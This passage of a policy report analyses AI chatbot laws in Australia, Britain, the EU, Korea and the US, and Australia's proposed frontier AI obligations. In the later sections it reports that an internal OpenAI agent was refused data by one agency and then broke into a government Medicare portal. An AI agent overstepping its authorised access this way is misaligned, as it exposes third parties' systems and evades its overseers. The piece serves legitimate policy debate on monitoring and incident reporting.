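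British online safety law was also slower to reach chatbots. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) says the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornography. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, adds that anything users share on a social platform counts as user content even if AI made it. So British law may cover a harmful answer that a teenager posts online but not the same answer when a chatbot gives it in private, a gap the Australian codes don't have.

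MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, prepares the way for illegal-content rules to cover AI chatbots. Chatbot providers could then face fines under the Online Safety Act, which IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) notes can reach 10 per cent of global revenue.

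The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. White & Case describes the country's emerging rules as aimed at particular risks, including companion chatbots, with state attorneys general doing much of the enforcement. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Bello y Villarino and Fraser go too far when they write that Trump has "prohibited" most state regulation of private AI.

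California passed two narrow but binding AI laws in 2025. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has a similar law on companion chatbots. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Its threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or US$1 billion in damage, so it would not apply to a chatbot's effect on one teenager.

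### Whether these laws would have protected young people

California's Senate Bill 243 most directly addresses the harm Walsh described in the Raine case. It took effect in January 2026, nearly nine months after Adam Raine died in California. The law lets injured people sue, so a family could point to a specific duty the company had broken instead of asking a court to create one. But OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help many times, so the outcome would depend on whether a court thought the company's protocol for preventing dangerous answers was adequate.

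The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is broader. It covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator can prove this by its effect, without proving that the company intended it, which would avoid the argument over OpenAI's motives. The regulator would still have to show that an agreeable chatbot "exploits" a lonely child rather than merely responding to one, and that the chatbot changed the child's behaviour.

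South Korea's law is much weaker here. Its grace period has an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life, so the science ministry could investigate after a teenager's death, but the rules it could enforce against an ordinary chatbot are mostly about notices and labels. Herald Business' *'Our Children's AI Safety Package Act' introduced in National Assembly* describes bills by Jo In-cheol, a member of the governing party, that would require age checks, a guardian's consent and a system for reporting exposure to suicide and self-harm risks. They would also give users a record of their conversations, which would help a family gather evidence. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilisation* dates the chatbot bill to 22 June 2026. Jo cited a child welfare organisation's survey in which 49.5 per cent of children and teenagers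 said they felt understood by AI.

In June the British government announced a different restriction, under which chatbots designed for sexual role-play or simulated relationships would be for adults only. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, welcome the attention to young people but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI. The restriction would also not cover a general chatbot like the one Adam used, which presented itself as a confidant rather than a partner.

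None of these laws clearly deals with flattery, which underlies much of Walsh's concern. Australia's duty of care, with its amendment on emotional dependence, comes closer than the Korean or British rules. But neither that duty nor the chatbot codes were in force when Walsh asked his question in February. He was right that Australia then had few binding rules for chatbots, though several countries he might have named had no better ones.

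Australia, the EU and Britain have largely converged on restricting apps that make fake nudes. The EU's ban began a week after Australia's parliament voted to let the eSafety Commissioner order the removal of these "nudify" apps, and Britain criminalised such tools in April. Lawmakers could agree on these apps without deciding how ordinary chatbots should behave.

### Whether Canada and Singapore invest so much more

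UNSW's two accounts give no source for Walsh's ratios, six to one for Canada and fifteen to one for Singapore, and don't specify whether they count government spending, private investment or both. The figures seem to be totals, because both accounts add that Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population, which would be an odd remark about figures already adjusted for population. If they are totals, the gap per person is about four times for Canada and 70 times for Singapore:

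6 × (28 million ÷ 41 million) ≈ 4

15 × (28 million ÷ 6 million) = 70

Walsh's ratio for Canada is plausible if he meant public money. In the National AI Plan, the Australian government counted more than $460 million in funding already available or committed to AI and related initiatives. Canada announced a C$2.4 billion package in April 2024, most of it for computing, which is between five and six times the Australian figure.

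Walsh's ratio for Singapore is harder to support. Singapore promised more than S$1 billion over five years in its 2024 budget and a similar amount for AI research in January 2026. Together these come to about five times the Australian total, or more than 20 times as much per person. Neither is close to Walsh's figure of fifteen. He may have counted other programmes or private investment. The comparison is also loose because governments choose which projects to call AI and announce money years before they spend it. Singapore plainly invests far more per person than Australia, but the exact multiple needs a source.

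Other Australian researchers make the same complaint, sometimes less carefully. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, argued in the University of Adelaide's *We are many orders of magnitude short on our investment* (2025) that Australia must spend much more on "sovereign AI", or AI that the country itself controls. "Many orders of magnitude" would imply a shortfall of at least a thousandfold. Even Walsh's figure for Singapore is barely more than one order of magnitude, or tenfold. Macquarie University's *Could Australia be left behind in the AI revolution?* calls federal spending minuscule and cites a budget allocation of about $40 million. But that allocation covered only one set of measures, and most public money for AI research comes through general grant schemes.

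The government replies partly that private investors are already coming. Its plan emphasises data centres, telecommunications and training for workers. A data centre brings construction work and computing capacity, but if an American company owns it and runs American models in it, Australia gains little of the expertise that Walsh and van den Hengel want. Charlton's remark about leasing "someone else's brainpower" suggests that ministers understand the difference between hosting data centres and having that expertise. The dispute is about how much public money to spend on developing it.

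Walsh's figure for research and development, 1.68 per cent of GDP, matches the Australian Bureau of Statistics' estimate for 2021–22, which covers research in every field by businesses, universities, governments and charities. It therefore doesn't measure how much Australia spends on AI, or how much of the total comes from government. Walsh called it a historic low, but the share was lower in the 1980s and 1990s, before peaking at more than 2 per cent around 2008.

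Walsh also wanted to double Australia's research spending "to bring us into line with other OECD nations". Doubling would take it to 3.36 per cent of GDP, above the average of about 2.7 per cent for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. With a GDP of $2.7 trillion, Australia would have to spend another $45 billion a year. Businesses carry out about half of the country's research, so the government could not simply fund the increase from the budget. It would have to persuade companies to do much more research, which depends on tax and industrial structure as much as on AI policy.

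### How much leverage a small market has

Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that Australia has "limited regulatory clout" because it isn't a significant player in AI the way it is in mining. A company that dislikes an Australian rule can threaten to withdraw its product. In 2021, Facebook blocked news on its Australian pages for about a week to protest a law that would make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the law.

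Platforms responded to Australia's social media law by removing or restricting millions of accounts, and they did not leave the country. Fear of the fine can't fully explain this. Roya News' *UK imposes new restrictions on AI chatbots* converts the maximum of $49.5 million to US$33.2 million, which is less than two hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. Companies may have cared more about their reputation, or about what other governments would do next.

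Other governments have followed Australia. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) states that the government plans "to use the same model" as Australia for its own under-16s social media ban, from the spring of 2027. If larger countries copy Australian rules, a company that withdraws from Australia avoids them only for a short time. So if others want to copy a small country's rule, that country has more influence over companies than their sales there would suggest, though copying doesn't show that the rule works.

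The social media law also required something companies could do in one country without changing the product elsewhere. Companies could follow some AI rules in the same way. A chatbot company, for example, could give Australian teenagers stricter settings, a local crisis number and no romantic role-play at fairly low cost. Rules about how a company trains a model, or what tests the model must pass before release, are different because the company usually builds one model for the whole world. A developer might delay the Australian release in response to such rules, and Australians would lose access while the model stayed the same.

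South Korea's AI law requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* reports that OpenAI and Google meet the criteria, one of which is a million daily users in the country. A popular chatbot could reach that number in Australia too. The requirement costs such companies very little and gives the regulator someone to contact and hold responsible. A similar rule would make it easier for Australian regulators and families to pursue a company with no office in the country, though it would not make overseas models safer.

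Governments can also apply pressure. Roya News notes that online safety laws of this kind have caused tension with the United States, home to most of the companies they affect. The American ambassador, for example, criticised the duty of care. Australia's relationship with Washington may therefore be the main limit on its leverage, and companies may be less willing to give up 28 million customers than their lobbyists suggest.

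## Mandatory rules for companies building the most advanced AI

When Walsh spoke in February 2026, ministers maintained that existing law could deal with AI. In July they announced AI legislation, but it was mainly about data centres and copyright. On 10 November they proposed six binding safety obligations for companies that develop frontier AI, and a regulator to enforce them. They did so only after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website and the company had taken almost three months to report it.

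### The Australian AI Standards and the Office of AI

Albanese announced the Australian AI Standards on 15 July in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He said the standards would make the government's existing expectations of large data centres mandatory. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and put at least as much energy into it as they take out. They would also pay for any extra water infrastructure. The standards would include the promise to artists about control of their work. In a media release with the same title, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton offered companies faster approvals and simpler compliance checks in return.

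Neither document proposed a safety duty for developers of AI models. Albanese said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment.

He did use Walsh's comparison with social media, asking people to imagine "if the world had acted a decade ago". He thought Australia was better placed this time because AI companies need land, energy and computing power, so a government can set terms before they build. This gives Australia leverage over a company that wants a data centre there, but much less over one that serves Australians from overseas, and an AI agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere.

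Albanese set up the Office of AI the same day in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The office coordinates the design of the standards and other ministers' work on AI, but it isn't a regulator. Albanese said the government's response had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and that AI needed the kind of coordination governments had once developed for civil aviation and genetics. Ministers kept their separate laws, but the change was a partial retreat from the National AI Plan, which had left each agency to handle AI in its own field.

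Albanese planned to seek the agreement of state and territory leaders in August and bring legislation to parliament early in 2027.

### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs the portal, which provides Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

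The agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed credentials, patient records or other personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but said a similar one elsewhere could be more serious. The assurance about patients relies at least partly on OpenAI's own investigation.

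News of the breach took 92 days to reach the AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, and another 29 passed before the company emailed Services Australia. The news then took nine more days to reach the Institute and the Prime Minister's office.

A legal reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If the deadline ran from the day a company discovered an incident, it would have shortened only the 29 days between discovery and reporting. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents closely enough to notice a break-in as it happened. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

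OpenAI's email, written with the help of AI, described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia checked the flaw and began fixing it. That was a sensible response to a tip about faulty software, but the more important news was that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system while doing research. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents, also heard about it nine days late.

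These details became public when the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. OpenAI had apologised on 29 September, writing that it "should have handled our response better".

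### What the Rapid Review recommended

The government commissioned a review of the incident in September. PM&C led the work with Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. On 10 November ministers released the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government has since published PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

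The reviewers found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. They also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this. Because staff were unsure whether the incident was new, nobody considered its wider implications early.

The main recommendations and conclusions fall under five themes:

| Theme | What the reviewers wanted |
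|---|---|
| Cooperation with AI companies | Exchange information and staff with frontier developers; encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia |
| Reporting | Consider mandatory reports with deadlines; explore protections for people and companies that report incidents and near misses |
| Criminal law | Consider penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to prevent harm |
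| Crisis response | Share information faster between agencies; revise plans for all the hazards that AI could make worse |
| Government cyber security | Use AI for defence, replace old technology and expose fewer systems to the internet |

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but under those on reporting and criminal law, officials need only "consider" or "explore" options, so the government could accept them and still do nothing. Albanese made a firmer promise on reporting in a separate list of obligations he announced the same day.

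Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, summarised the review selectively when he said it made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". The reviewers praised the procedures for handling ordinary attacks, but also warned that more AI incidents were likely and pointed to comparable incidents abroad, which OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI company, had since revealed.

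The agencies were partly reviewing themselves. Services Australia had handled the email, and the AI Safety Institute was the body ministers had cited as their source of AI expertise. Their criticism of government procedures suggests they took the job seriously. Still, an outside expert could more easily have asked whether the institute should have found out sooner, or whether ministers should already have had reporting rules.

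The reviewers wanted both close cooperation with AI companies and "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". These aims can conflict, since a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report a near miss. The reviewers suggested protections like those in Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Parliament could prevent a regulator from using a company's report against that company, but still let the regulator gather its own evidence so that the company couldn't escape punishment just by reporting what it did.

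### The six obligations

On 25 September, before the review finished, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws in 2027 might include compulsory reporting. In November Albanese added five other obligations and promised that a new AI safety regulator would enforce them all. He justified the change by pointing to "other parts of the world without guardrails or standards", less than a year after his government had dropped its own mandatory guardrails.

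According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the six duties would apply to frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. A bank or café that only uses such a model would have no new duties. This avoids the main fault of the 2024 proposal, its vague scope, although the government still has to specify which models count as the most advanced. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists all six duties.

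Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Covering development matters because the agent that broke into the portal was internal, so a rule limited to released products would not have applied to it. Security controls can stop thieves from stealing a model or stop a model from entering systems without permission. The government hasn't specified which controls it wants, but the June incident shows a need for the second kind.

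They would also have to identify and manage serious risks from their models. White describes this in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* as a requirement to conduct risk assessments. The government has not listed the risks or said how much risk is acceptable. If it leaves both to the companies, a developer could identify a danger, decide it was tolerable, and still comply with the rules.

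The third obligation is to notify the government rapidly of incidents. Accounts differ on which incidents this covers. Bot Mutiny's list includes incidents of any kind, while So refers to cybersecurity incidents. The reviewers had suggested a broad scheme that would include "misaligned behaviour", meaning AI acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. California's frontier AI law generally gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. Under the same deadline in Australia, OpenAI's email would have been at least two weeks late.

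Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This could be the most useful change for the institute, which now depends on voluntary agreements. But the government has not said whether testing would come before release, whether the institute could examine a model without its safeguards, or whether a bad result could delay a product. The institute would still answer to the minister.

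A company would also have to publish and maintain a safety and security framework explaining how it governs itself and manages risk. The extra cost should be small, because large developers already have such documents and California requires them. The benefit depends on whether the regulator can punish a company for breaking its own framework. Companies may promise less if they can be punished, but without that threat a framework may have little effect on their behaviour. The Raine case suggests how far a chatbot's answers can depart from its developer's written rules.

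Finally, companies would have to respond to updated standards as technology changes. This fits Collingridge's advice to choose rules that are easy to correct, because the government could revise the details without passing a new Act. It would also make the obligations harder for companies to plan for. The effects would depend largely on who may change the standards and whether parliament can reject a change.

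By early December the government had settled the outline but few of the details:

| Question | What the government has said | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of the most advanced models that operate in Australia | Any threshold for computing power, capability or revenue; what counts as operating there |
| How fast must they report? | "Rapidly" | The deadline, when it starts to run, and which incidents count |
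| Who checks? | The AI Safety Institute tests models and the regulator supervises | The institute's access and extra funding; the regulator's budget and independence |
| What is the penalty? | "Significant" penalties | The amount, and whether executives could be personally liable |
| Will there be new crimes? | Departments will consider options | Whether the government will propose any offence |
| When will it happen? | A bill in 2027 | The dates for introducing the bill and starting the rules |

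The regulator does not exist yet. So writes that the government "has established" it, but Xinhua reports that the planned legislation will do so.

The threshold will be hard to set. A limit based on the computing used in training is easy to check but goes out of date when developers learn to build capable models with less computing. A limit based on capability is closer to the real concern, but someone must test a model before knowing whether the law covers it. The word "operate" is also a problem, because a developer with no business in Australia may release a model that anyone can download and that Australians use every day. Companies with Australian customers or offices would be the easiest to regulate, whether or not they were the most dangerous.

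Finding skilled staff could be just as difficult. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious incidents. The society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" His question is fair because the institute has a small budget, which ministers set before giving it this job.

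### Responsibility for what agents do

None of the six obligations limits what an agent may do without human approval. In June, the agent was denied access to one government website and then moved on to another. A rule could require developers to confine agents during training, or to make agents stop and ask a person when they are denied access. Such a rule would slow some legitimate work, including security testing. The obligation on security controls might eventually require something similar, but the government has not committed to that.

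OpenAI made a voluntary change after the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told parliament's joint committee on AI in early October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not. This would help shorten delays like the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the incident. But the agent can still act before staff stop it, so the change works only if the monitoring is reliable and somebody responds in time.

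Criminal responsibility is also unclear. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that several Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI, but *The Guardian* reported that the company would not face criminal penalties. Australia's computer crime laws generally require that a person intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. That is difficult to prove if a company gives an agent a harmless research task and the agent breaks into a system on its own. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

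The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would address this difficulty because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the harm. A company could be guilty if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. As the reviewers described it, however, the AI offence applies to the developer. In June OpenAI both developed and ran the agent. But if an Australian business ran an agent built on OpenAI's model and the agent broke into a competitor's system, a court might have to divide responsibility between the developer, the business and the employee who wrote the instructions.

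The government also hasn't said who would compensate the victim. The six obligations are duties to the public that a regulator would enforce, and nothing announced so far gives a business or a patient a right to sue. Someone harmed by an agent would have to sue for negligence or under consumer law, and would face the same problems of proof as a family suing over a chatbot.

Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the new rules. The late email probably would have, if "rapidly" is binding. The break-in might not have broken the rules if OpenAI could show that its controls were reasonable at the time.

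Walsh responded to the announcement by calling for a further measure, criminal liability for the executives who run AI companies, according to *The Guardian*, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. He said that Australia and other countries had already tried fines, but that the companies were so rich that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough".

He is right about fixed fines such as the $49.5 million maximum under the online safety codes, but fines based on revenue can be much larger. The new digital duty of care sets a maximum of 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, which could be about US$10 billion for a company the size of Meta. Regulators may hesitate to seek such sums, and foreign companies may resist paying, but the amount is large enough to matter.

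Personal liability could still influence decisions that a fine would not, because executives could go to prison themselves, whereas shareholders ultimately pay for a company's fines. Australian workplace safety law already makes company officers personally responsible for taking care that the business meets its duties. But many AI executives live in the United States, where an Australian court would have trouble reaching them. The failure-to-prevent offence, as described, applies to the company, so it would not create the personal liability Walsh wants. The other option, criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", might apply to executives if parliament writes it that way.

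### The joint committee on AI

Parliament was also examining AI before the Medicare incident became public. Both houses agreed on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee had about three months to deliver its final report, which was due on 30 November.

Kwon's appearance led to the committee's dispute with Walsh. Senator Duniam, of the opposition Liberal Party, complained that Walsh had not sent his questions in advance. Duniam had a point, since Walsh had promised in February to offer advice in public and questions are most useful before a hearing. But members of parliament shouldn't have to depend on a professor volunteering the right questions. The cancelled AI Advisory Body would have advised ministers and regulators, not the committee, but the committee could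 have used any work it published to prepare.

On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The government's independent evaluation requirement is similar but less intrusive, because an evaluator who visits to test a finished model may not see what happens during training. An expert inside OpenAI might have learned of the breach in August, or possibly earlier, but would still have needed access to the company's records and the freedom to report what they contained.

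The condition about training affects only companies that want to train models in Australia, so a company can avoid it by training elsewhere.

The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. If ministers did influence the advice, it would be less useful as a check on them. But the letter called for more intrusive supervision of AI companies than the government announced four weeks later.

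The committee published its final report by 24 November, two weeks after Albanese announced the regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* counts more than 40 recommendations. They include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI; payment for creators whose work trains models, with penalties for companies that don't comply; and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools. The government does not have to accept any of them.

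A permanent committee would partly address Walsh's complaint about advice. It could question companies and regulators in public, and its members would not all belong to the government. But they would be politicians, and would need their own technical advisers to judge the answers.

### How industry responded

Companies showed less alarm about the proposal than some had about the 2024 guardrails. Kwon had already told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and after the November announcement a spokesperson said the company would work with the government on drafting the legislation. OpenAI has good reason to cooperate after a breach it has apologised for. It also has an interest in the details, and a company can support a reporting rule while lobbying for a long deadline and a narrow definition of an incident.

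In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the committee's recommendations a solid start if action followed. Most businesses like theirs use or adapt other companies' models, so the six obligations would probably not apply to them directly.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted to "attract training compute to Australia" and called copyright licensing arrangements the main barrier. The reviewers reasoned similarly when they recommended encouraging AI companies to work in Australia as a way to "maximise leverage" over them.

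Arabia is partly right but overstates the argument. A regulator can inspect a local facility more easily than one in California, and a company with a costly data centre in Australia has more to lose by ignoring the law. But the eSafety Commissioner has already changed how some foreign "nudify" services treat Australians, even though Australia doesn't host their computers. A country that depends on a few large investors may also become more reluctant to penalise them. And if attracting those investors requires weakening copyright, the government would have to break Albanese's promise that artists would control both the use and the price of their work.

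### What the proposal gives Walsh and what it does for children

The government has now promised the dedicated AI legislation that Walsh asked for in February, but only for frontier AI and with no date for a bill. He has not got the independent expert advice he wanted. The regulator and the institute would add expertise within government, but neither is a panel of outsiders free to criticise ministers. The November announcement included no new money for research. The standards for data centres may bring more computing capacity to Australia, but private companies would own much of it, and Australian researchers might not be able to use it.

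Ministers also acted for a different reason than the one Walsh gave. He had talked mainly about scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm young people, whereas they acted on frontier AI after an AI agent had embarrassed a government agency. In the National AI Plan, the government had promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if stronger rules proved necessary, so ministers can say they kept their word. Walsh can object that they waited for an incident and were lucky it was minor.

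The proposal does little directly for children. Its six obligations include no age checks, no rules on emotional dependence and no standard for answering a suicidal user. They would probably not cover a companion app built on an older or smaller model. In July Albanese mentioned the risks chatbots pose to children as separate work, alongside the digital duty of care, and the ministers who spoke in November concentrated on cyber security.

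But the 15-year-old in Brisbane uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI would almost certainly count as a frontier company. Whether the rules helped would then depend on how they defined "serious risks" and "incidents". If serious risks include harm to users' mental health, OpenAI would have to assess how its models treat distressed teenagers. If incidents include deaths and serious injuries linked to a chatbot, the government would hear about them from the company rather than years later from a court case. Ministers could write both definitions broadly without adding a new obligation.

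The right to evaluate models could help even if the definitions are narrow. The AI Safety Institute could use it to check whether a new version of ChatGPT flatters users or encourages them during long conversations about suicide, and give the results to the eSafety Commissioner. The bill would have to let the two bodies share confidential results, and the institute would have to treat children's safety as part of its work on frontier AI.
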